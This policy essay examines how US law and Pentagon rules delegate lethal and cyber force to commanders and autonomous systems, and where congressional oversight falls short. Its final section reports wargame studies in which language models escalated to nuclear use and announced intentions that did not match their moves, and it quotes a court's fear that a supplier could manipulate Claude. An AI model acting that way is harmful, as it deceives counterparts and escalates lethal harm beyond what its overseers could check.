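- In January 2021 Joe Biden required White House approval for strikes outside the recognised war zones, as a temporary measure. His permanent rules, from October 2022, required the president to approve each person added to the target list, with an exception for self-defence.
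- In February 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had lifted Biden's limits and that his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given commanders wider latitude over whom to strike. So far as is publicly known, this is the arrangement now in force. The Pentagon did not publish the directive.

Under the 2013 and 2022 rules, an investigator could trace a strike to a few named officials, and often to the president. Under the 2017 and 2025 rules, an investigator may be able to trace it only as far as a commander who followed a plan. None of these rules gave Congress a vote, and each president could discard the previous one's rules without anyone else's approval.

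In December 2013, Congress passed a reporting requirement that is now section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of any "sensitive military operation". The term covers lethal and capture operations outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, including single strikes that would not be reported as wars and some operations carried out in self-defence.

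Section 130f does not cover strikes inside a declared theatre. It also excludes CIA strikes, because the agency reports covert action to the intelligence committees. The foreign affairs committees, which deal with the country that was hit, do not receive notices under the section. Ravert found that no single committee sees all the information on drones. Congress held four hearings on drone strikes between 2008 and 2017, and none led directly to legislation.

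### The cyber memorandum of 2018

Obama also required several agencies to agree on offensive cyber operations, which could take a long time. In one case, the United States planned to sabotage servers used by the Islamic State, and officials argued for weeks over whether to warn the countries where the servers were located. In August 2018 Trump replaced Obama's rules with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to Deeks, it apparently let military commanders make far more of these decisions and gave other agencies less say. A separate secret order seems to have given the CIA similar freedom for covert cyberattacks.

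That year the Pentagon adopted a strategy called "defend forward", under which its operators work constantly inside adversaries' networks to disrupt attacks early. The Biden administration kept it. Ravert considers the strategy sound in theory but notes that there is no agreed measure of success, so Congress cannot easily judge whether the added risk is worthwhile.

Members of Congress spent months trying to see the memorandum, and the White House had shown it to them by March 2020, a year and a half after Trump signed it. Shortly before he issued it, Congress had widened the military's authority in cyberspace. A provision of the defence act for 2019 allows the president or defence secretary to direct Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to counter an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the United States by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Chesney called this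 a very narrow authorisation for the use of military force. Congress had approved this kind of conflict, but for months its members could not read the new rules on who could start an operation.

Congress was still better informed about the cyber memorandum than it had been about nuclear predelegation, which the Pentagon misled it about in 1975. It knew in 2018 that the memorandum existed and roughly what it did, and eventually read it, though voters still have not.

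Congress enacted section 395, the cyber counterpart to section 130f, in the defence act for 2018. It requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The requirement covers only operations intended to have effects somewhere that American forces are not already in hostilities. Since a change in the 2020 act, officials must also have judged the risk of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects to be medium or high for the requirement to apply. A related law requires quarterly briefings on cyber operations.

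The largest gap in section 395 is that the Pentagon rates the risk of its own operations, so those it rates as low-risk go unreported at the time. The section also excludes covert action. The 2019 act had already classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the law on presidential findings. Ravert concludes that most offensive cyber operations now fall outside the War Powers Resolution, the covert action law and the 48-hour notice.

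Section 395 is written for operations that someone assesses beforehand. In the air-base scenario, the Air Force would have assessed the software only once, when it went into service. Reviewers would have rated the system before anyone knew which target it would choose, so if they gave it a low rating, the notice requirement might not apply even to a response that started a war. Congress could close this gap by requiring notice of any automated response that has effects in another country, whatever its rating.

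### Ashley Deeks on cyber autonomy

Deeks's 2020 article considers what happens to legislatures once automated cyber software is common. Attacks on networks can move faster than people can react, so states have a strong reason to automate their defences. One Pentagon tool already inspected three million data packets a second. The National Security Agency reportedly sought a system that would also launch counterattacks by itself.

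Deeks describes several ways this kind of software could bring a state into conflict without warning. Attackers route their operations through other people's computers, so an automatic reply may hit a country that had no part in the attack. Two autonomous systems may react to each other before anyone can intervene, as trading algorithms do in a stock market "flash crash". A third state might deliberately provoke an exchange between two rivals.

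Some scholars think the danger is exaggerated because cyber exchanges have rarely escalated. They point out that a state often lacks a suitable tool when it wants to retaliate, and that leaders hesitate. Deeks replies that autonomous systems would weaken these restraints, since such systems may need less human effort to break into a network and would give officials fewer chances to signal their intentions. Her reply is plausible but untested, and she acknowledges that fully autonomous offensive systems may still have been speculative when she wrote.

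She expects legislatures to lose influence before, during and after an incident. Beforehand, they may not know that a system exists, or may not understand it. In 2013 the US intelligence director admitted that the National Security Agency had misdescribed a surveillance programme to a court, partly because its staff had no shared understanding of how the technology worked. The problem is worse for smaller parliaments such as Hungary's, whose defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004. During an incident there is no time to consult anyone, and a report due within 48 hours may arrive after the conflict has grown. Afterwards, legislators must rely on technical reconstructions, because there is no battlefield for journalists to visit.

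Other democracies have stronger rules on paper. Germany's constitutional court requires parliament's approval before the armed forces deploy abroad for non-defensive purposes. In France, the government must notify the National Assembly within three days of an intervention abroad and needs its approval to continue beyond four months. The British government has accepted since 2011 that the House of Commons should normally debate a deployment first, though it struck Syria in 2018 without a prior debate. Deeks observes that rules like these may apply only to troop deployments or may exempt emergencies, and a sudden cyberattack could fall outside them for either reason.

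Deeks also expects power to shift within governments towards defence ministries, which build and operate the tools, while foreign and justice ministries often lack the expertise to question them. But she thinks automation could also have the opposite effect. Programmers must settle the rules before a system runs, which gives diplomats and civilian lawyers time to argue over them that they would not have in the middle of a battle. The 2018 memorandum reduced other agencies' influence, which suggests that they will not get this chance unless someone insists on it.

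Her remedies mostly use that period before deployment:

- Legislatures should hire technical staff, train those who work on national security, and ask to watch the military test its systems.
- Laws should specify the adversaries against which the military may use autonomous tools and the effects it may cause. They could also require hard stops on escalation, reversible effects, explainable software, or human confirmation of a target.
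- The 48-hour reports should also go to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and should cover operations against any country.
- A commission of independent experts with security clearances could review the systems and publish an unclassified report.
- Foreign and justice ministries should help to write the military's rules of engagement for these systems.

The list of adversaries is probably the most promising item, and the 2018 authorisation against four countries shows how it could work. Software relying on that law would have to establish that an attack came from one of the four, which few systems could do reliably. Deeks points out that a fifth country could disguise its attacks as, say, Iranian to provoke a response. If the law did not apply, government lawyers might also rely on the president's constitutional powers. Deeks later examined whether those powers allow a president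 to hand such decisions to a machine.

The commission would help with a different problem, because it could question engineers at length and in secret. But it would be little use without access, and Congress had to struggle for months just to read a memorandum.

### The nuclear comparison

In a 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers asked whether Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear commanders was a good model for cyber defence. They found that nuclear and cyber attacks are both fast, can both come as a surprise, and both involve technology that few politicians understand. Cyberattacks may be so fast that even a commander with advance authority would act too late, which would leave only an automated response.

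Feaver and Geers thought two differences should make leaders more cautious than Eisenhower was about delegating authority to commanders. A ballistic missile has "a return address", whereas investigators often trace a cyberattack to a hijacked computer and then lose the trail. In 2008 someone planted malicious code on American military networks in the Middle East, and the Pentagon could not establish precisely who was responsible. The second difference is that no known cyberattack threatens a country's survival, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of delegating. Feaver and Geers therefore expected cyber commanders to have a harder time winning that authority than their nuclear predecessors had.

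The 2018 memorandum, issued about a year after Feaver and Geers's chapter, suggests that they drew the wrong political conclusion from the low impact of cyber operations. Small stakes weaken the case for delegation, but they also make each delegation seem less risky. Eisenhower worried over his nuclear instructions for years because one mistake could have destroyed a continent. A president who lets a commander disable a server in another country takes a much smaller risk each time, though commanders may use the authority often. Feaver and Geers did allow for this near the end of the chapter, where they thought cyber authority more likely than nuclear authority to extend beyond defence.

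Their advice on attribution holds up better. They would let defenders block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, but would require a positive identification before any significant retaliation. Under that rule, the air-base software could cut off the intruders at once, but it could not set off the implant in the power station on a 94 per cent estimate unless somebody had decided that 94 per cent counts as a positive identification.

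Feaver and Geers also doubted that an aggressive counterattack would need advance authority, because it takes so much human planning. They cited Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that a sophisticated cyberattack takes months or years of preparation. Software that chooses when to strike still depends on that work. Someone had to break into the power station's network and leave the implant there long before the night of the attack. Deeks suggests that legislators ask for information about this kind of preparation, which often begins as intelligence gathering. A committee that learned of the implant when operators installed it could have asked why a defensive system needed a way to damage a power station.

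## Rules for delegating force to machines, 2012 to 2026

Operators who hide an implant in a foreign power station have already made part of the decision to attack it. In the air-base scenario, software makes the rest of the decision, and lawyers could classify that software as either a weapon or a delegate. If it is a weapon, the president chose to use force by switching it on, much as an officer who lays a mine chooses to use force against whoever steps on it. If it is a delegate, the president has handed the choice to the software and needs legal authority to do so.

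The mine comparison works for simple devices. Sailors who put a Phalanx gun into its autonomous mode know what it will shoot at (fast objects flying towards the ship), roughly where, and for how long. The president who approved the air-base software knew much less, because the software still had to determine whether an attack had taken place, which country was behind it and how much damage would be a proportionate response. Under international law, whoever resorts to force is expected to make those judgments. The more of them a system makes after the last human decision, the more it resembles a delegate. The Ninth Circuit had a chance to draw a line between devices and delegates in Clifford Johnson's lawsuit over launch on warning, but it declined to rule.

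### Who can receive the president's powers

Ashley Deeks addressed the problem in two 2024 articles. *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* examines whether a president could lawfully let an autonomous system start a war. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* examines how presidents have delegated national security powers in the past, mostly to people.

Deeks argues that delegation weakens civilian command and leaves decisions to junior officials who are less alert to other events in foreign policy. Some past delegations departed from limits that Congress had set. She also found that Congress does not know all the delegations in force, and that even presidents may not.

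Software would change these drawbacks. A program has no temper or service loyalty, so it would not stretch an order as Curtis LeMay proposed to. But it has only the data its designers gave it. Suppose the neighbour's foreign minister was on a plane to settle the quarrel on the night of the fire. A general might have heard about the visit and waited, but the software would have gone ahead because it had no data about the visit.

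Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code, the general statute on presidential delegation, lets a president delegate a function assigned to the president by law, but only to the head of a department or agency or to an official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. The president must delegate in writing and remains responsible for what the official does. A computer program is neither an agency head nor a Senate-confirmed official, so a president could not use section 301 to delegate a function to it.

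Government lawyers have ways round this. The next section of the Code preserves any power to delegate that a president has apart from the statute, and they would argue that a commander in chief has broad power to delegate. They could also advise the president to delegate to the defence secretary, whom section 301 covers, and treat the software as equipment that the secretary's subordinates operate. The software would then count as a weapon rather than a delegate, at least on paper. A named person would also be attached to every step, which would help any later investigation.

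Congress can forbid delegation of a power that it grants, since section 301 does not apply where a law prohibits delegation. How far Congress can restrict powers that a president claims directly from the Constitution is less clear. Deeks considers this a difficult question, especially when the delegation is classified, and notes that presidents have resisted even limits that look reasonable. Congress has a stronger legal position when it funds the system, as in section 224 of the 1987 defence act, which bars money for certain missile defences that could fire without a human decision. A reporting requirement is even easier to defend, because the president can still delegate. Deeks proposes that both branches disclose existing delegations more consistently.

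### When a person is too slow

Military writers use the word "hyperwar" for fighting so fast that people cannot take part in each decision. Deeks expects it to pressure presidents to delegate decisions, eventually to AI systems. The case for delegating is strongest in missile defence. A captain who took ten seconds over each of forty incoming missiles would need almost seven minutes. Missiles that skim the sea may arrive less than two minutes after they come over the horizon, so a rule that required a decision on each one would lose the ship.

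When events move too fast for the president to decide, the practical alternative to software is often a junior officer. Admiral Felt reportedly passed his nuclear authority down a level because his line to Washington kept failing. Decisions made by a program that applies thresholds the president has read and signed might match the president's wishes more closely than a tired lieutenant's would.

Speed matters much more for stopping an attack than for answering one. A ship cannot wait to shoot down a missile, but it can usually wait an hour before striking the country that seems to have launched it. The exception is a counter-attack that is the only way to stop the harm, such as disabling the server sending malicious code. A law that separated interception from counter-attack, much as Feaver and Geers proposed for cyber defence, would keep most of the benefit of automation and would leave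 a person to make the decision most likely to start a war.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named another objection the "responsibility gap". People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does because they could have predicted and controlled it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have foreseen, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame.

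In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. The programmer may have warned the buyer that the system would sometimes choose badly, the commander accepted that risk but did not pick the target, and nobody can punish the machine in a way that would mean something to its victims. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full blame for what they do. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

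Lawyers often argue that the old rules still apply. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a detailed comparison of the proposals before Congress, argues that command responsibility, state responsibility and, where it fits, individual criminal responsibility still hold whether or not a military uses AI.

A state answers under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual was at fault, so the neighbour could demand compensation for the power station, but that would do little for the state's own voters. Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. It is hard to apply here because software cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for instance by using a system that had failed its tests. If the commander had tested it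 carefully, the responsibility gap Sparrow describes would exist, and a criminal court would probably have nobody to convict.

Democratic accountability requires less than a criminal conviction does, since Bovens's definition does not require the decision-maker to be guilty of anything. It would be unfair to imprison a president for an error that no one could foresee, but not obviously unfair to vote that president out for having trusted the system. The responsibility gap is therefore a bigger problem for criminal law than for elections.

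The lack of an explanation, the inner of Deeks's two black boxes, is harder to overcome. Just Security's comparison notes that bad data, operator error and weak oversight may also combine to cause a single wrongful strike. Rules can help by requiring someone to accept responsibility and keep records before the system runs.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is an internal Pentagon order, Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. It was meant to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", whether from human error, faulty code or enemy hacking.

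The current version of the order is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

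The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it. It goes through a second review before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request instructions. Defences such as the Phalanx are exempt from senior review if a person supervises them and they protect ships or bases from sudden or massed attack. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review but not the separate legal review.

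Under the directive, if a drone carrying semi-autonomous weapons loses its link, the weapons may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. This is almost the reverse of Eisenhower's instructions, which gave his commanders authority when they lost contact with Washington.

The review helps accountability by identifying who approved a weapon. If the weapon kills the wrong people, an investigator can ask the three officials why they approved it or, if the deputy secretary waived the review, ask the deputy secretary why. The weakness is that the Pentagon writes the rule, applies it and can waive it.

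The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not have applied to the air-base software. It does not cover software that only advises, because such software is not a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends an update.

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

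### A supplier's conditions

In 2026 Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude models, tried to limit the military's use of AI by contract. It had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court's opinion as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

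In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's model Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

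Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. She ruled that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The September ruling, the latest, lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

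The Pentagon has a democratic argument on its side. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that could quietly alter a model during an operation would have a power over the armed forces that nobody had given it. But a promise to stay within "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and in early 2026 the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons were in a directive that the Pentagon could waive or rewrite. Anthropic's clause was a poor substitute for a statute, since the company could have dropped it at any time without telling the public, but few other limits were outside the Pentagon's control.

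The Washington judges were also willing to decide the case, whereas the Ninth Circuit had been unwilling to decide Johnson's. Because the dispute was over purchasing, the judges had a statute to apply and a company with standing to sue. The government therefore had to defend its reasons in public, which it has not had to do in most disputes over the use of force.

### What Congress already requires

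Congress has regulated autonomous weapons mostly by requiring the Pentagon to report on them. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 added reports on waivers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. A primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026) covers the directive and its history.

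The waiver reports are the most useful of these, because Congress learns from them when the Pentagon has skipped its own procedure. But they don't cover systems outside the directive, such as cyber weapons and advisory software. For AI more broadly, the same act provides for a committee of senior officials, who are to write policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced systems, and a common method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Both are internal, and outsiders have no say in either.

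Congress has gone a little further on nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. The wording covers what happens after the president decides, so it does not restrict software that helps to produce the warning on which the president relies, even though the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were failures of warning. The provision is also a statement of policy and, unlike section 224, does not ban anything.

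### The bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, several U.S. senators introduced bills on military AI as more reports emerged that the U.S. military had used it in Venezuela and Iran. Just Security's comparison covers six bills. Elissa Slotkin's is narrow and relies almost entirely on prohibitions. Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's is also narrow, and would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its operators' skills.

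Kelly's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly got part of the bill's approach into the Senate's defence bill, where it would write a 2023 Pentagon policy into law. A defence secretary could then no longer repeal the policy alone. A professor the journal interviewed linked the measure to public fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

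Adam Schiff's bill addresses that fear most directly. The Pentagon would have to name a commander who answers, under both military and international law, for every engagement or "class of engagements". The phrase "class of engagements" would allow one officer to answer for every shot a system fires under a standing order. That is probably unavoidable with fast defences, and a committee would still have someone to summon.

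The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), Schiff's bill, defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the Pentagon's directive does. The bill covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own, while the directive's definition requires that a weapon "select and engage" them. Under the directive, a missile that homes in on a target its operator picked is semi-autonomous. Under the bill's "or", it could count as autonomous, and the Pentagon might have to put many ordinary guided missiles through the new procedures.

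The exceptions matter as much as the rules:

- Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in "extraordinary circumstances", if the system's error rate is no worse than a trained human's.
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some supervised systems that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided the Pentagon notifies Congress and Congress does not object.
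- Kirsten Gillibrand would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some high-consequence uses of AI if immediate notice could harm national security.

Slotkin's comparison with human error is sensible, but it depends on who does the testing. If the Coons and Reed exception let Congress object by anything short of a new law, the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision would probably make the objection unenforceable, and only the notice requirement would remain in force. Gillibrand's delay resembles the "timely fashion" language that failed in the Iran-Contra affair.

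The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) is the most thorough on incidents, listing tampering with training data, newly found ways to break into a model, and "any materially concerning model behavior". Under that rule, an air force would have a reportable incident when its software began to misjudge intruders, well before a mistake set a power station on fire.

### The House and Senate defence bills

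These ideas had their best chance of becoming law in the annual defence act, through which Congress authorises military spending and sets much of defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for the 2027 fiscal year on 10 June. The draft's main AI section, 1647, largely follows the Coons and Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

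Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", comply with the law, and understand the setting in which the weapon operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own level of human judgment. It would review each system at the design stage and again before fielding, test it in realistic conditions, and keep a repository of failures. Operators would learn how to question and override the system.

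The word "or" is again important. An officer who watches a system and can switch it off would seem to meet the part of the definition about control. Section 224 is stricter about boost-phase missile defence and requires an affirmative decision to fire. Whether an officer with an off switch can exercise real judgement is a question for experiments, but the bill largely presupposes the answer.

Section 1647 would also prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, to carry out certain surveillance within the United States, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. These prohibitions come from Slotkin's bill, but Section 1647 omits her waiver. Section 1653 would require the defence secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear human chain of command.

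The House version is looser. Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and would leave most of the content to the department, though the revised directive would have to address human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and human intervention. The House version is more explicit about advisory software, since the directive would also have to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists examples from the House text, including operational planning, target development and recommendations to engage targets.

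Section 1502 would set up a programme through which military staff and contractors report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, incidents would include events in which a system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, so near misses would count. Pilots also report near misses, because there are many more of them than crashes.

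| Rule | Status | Autonomous weapons | Software that only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy, under revision by presidential order | Covered, except cyber | Not covered |
| Waiver reports, 2026 act, section 1061 | Law | Covered when the Pentagon waives the directive | Not covered |
| Senate section 1647 | Proposed | Covered | Covered if the military uses it in targeting |
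| Senate section 1653 | Proposed | Covered | Covered only as part of a weapon or its chain of command |
| House section 1502 | Proposed | Covered if the system counts as AI | Covered |
| House section 1524 | Proposed | Covered | Covered, including planning tools |

House section 1524 would help most in the version of the air-base scenario where software gives the president a 94 per cent estimate and the president approves the counter-attack. It could at least require the Pentagon to make the source of that estimate traceable. But it would bind only the Pentagon, and if the estimate came from the CIA or White House staff, none of the four sections would clearly apply. The senators and representatives who drafted them were mainly thinking about targets in a war already under way.

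Even for targeting, neither version sets how much time or information an operator needs or limits the pace of operations, according to Just Security's comparison. Few of the proposals specify which records the Pentagon would have to keep so that someone could reconstruct a decision, and those records would be of limited use until it is clear who may inspect them.

The bill is not law. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with Democrats objecting that it amounted to support for the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. The House also voted to attach a disputed voter identification bill. President Trump had said he would not sign anything else until that bill reached his desk.

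In mid-October, analysts were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). As of early December, negotiators have not agreed on a text. They often finish in December or January, and the bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in early January.

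The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command before Congress has passed the statute needed to create it. Hegseth wants the command to be a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. The officials setting it up wrote on 30 November that, if the legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

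## Experiments on human supervision and public blame, 2015 to 2026

Section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill would require operators to be able to supervise an AI weapon and stop it. This would protect people only if the operator notices when the weapon is wrong. Accountability to voters similarly depends on the public blaming the people responsible when an automated system kills by mistake. Researchers have tested both assumptions in surveys, and have also recorded what language models, the software behind chatbots, recommend in invented nuclear crises.

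### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on military automation bias, which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. (Michael Horowitz is also the official who presented the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons.) Participants learned to tell their own country's planes from an enemy's by a few visible features, and practised five times. They then classified ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds for each.

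After most answers, a "team member" offered a second opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, and a harder round raised it by about three and a half. People followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but they preferred a half-trained AI to a half-trained human.

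After adjusting for other differences, the chance that participants changed their answer on AI advice was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that complete beginners distrust the technology, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and real experience corrects the overconfidence. Participants who got every practice plane right changed their answer on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

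These rates measure how easily advice swayed people, but not how often it misled them, because some of the advice was correct and switching was then sensible.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished good switches from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample aged 25 or younger who had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

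The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but those percentages also count the rounds in which the advice was right. According to the paper's statistical model, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of following the advice when it was wrong, and a member of the public about 18 per cent. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young public made no real distinction.

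This is encouraging for anyone who relies on trained operators, but it is weak evidence that training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start (77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent), they took the test three years later, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of West Point's training from that of its admissions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

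They also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion. Both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This suggests that people supervising machines err mostly by rejecting good information. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the *Vincennes* made this error when the ship's computer had correctly identified the airliner.

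The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, though. The paper counts 516 easy rounds for the cadets. The 236 cadets played ten rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them and half the rounds easy, which gives about 519 easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the cadet was right the first time and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer doesn't show distrust. People surely reject some good advice, but this experiment doesn't show how often.

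### What an aircraft quiz leaves out

The researchers left the harder rounds out of the accuracy count because participants could not check the advice when a feature of the plane was completely hidden. A president who receives a 94 per cent estimate in the air-base scenario cannot check it either. The experiment's most reassuring result therefore comes from the conditions least like a decision to go to war.

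Participants could change an answer only when they received advice, so the design also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

The advice in the quiz was wrong often enough to keep people alert, but a military would presumably field software only if it was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when it is erratic. An operator who has seen the software get 999 cases right has little reason to examine the thousandth closely. If legislators require both accurate software and a vigilant operator, the software's accuracy may make the operator less vigilant.

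An organisation's procedures can have the same effect as an individual's bias. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people. Faulty automated identification and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings were both partly to blame. Overseers can investigate such a practice more easily than a lapse of attention, because a committee can ask the people who wrote or tolerated it why they did so.

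*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer than cadets to the people who would advise a president. The conjoint experiment varied several features at once to find out which ones shape officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that military people trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of its proper use and oversight. An officer who expresses that attitude in a survey may still accept an AI recommendation when tired.

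### Language models in nuclear crises

How good human supervision has to be depends on how bad the system's advice can get. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2024 studies that tested language models in simulated conflicts. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Three studies published in 2026 used newer models and found very different rates of nuclear use.

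In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 two-player games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model playing the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from thirty options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a side's chosen action with a harsher one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

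At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called the model cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change, and 21 games is a small sample.

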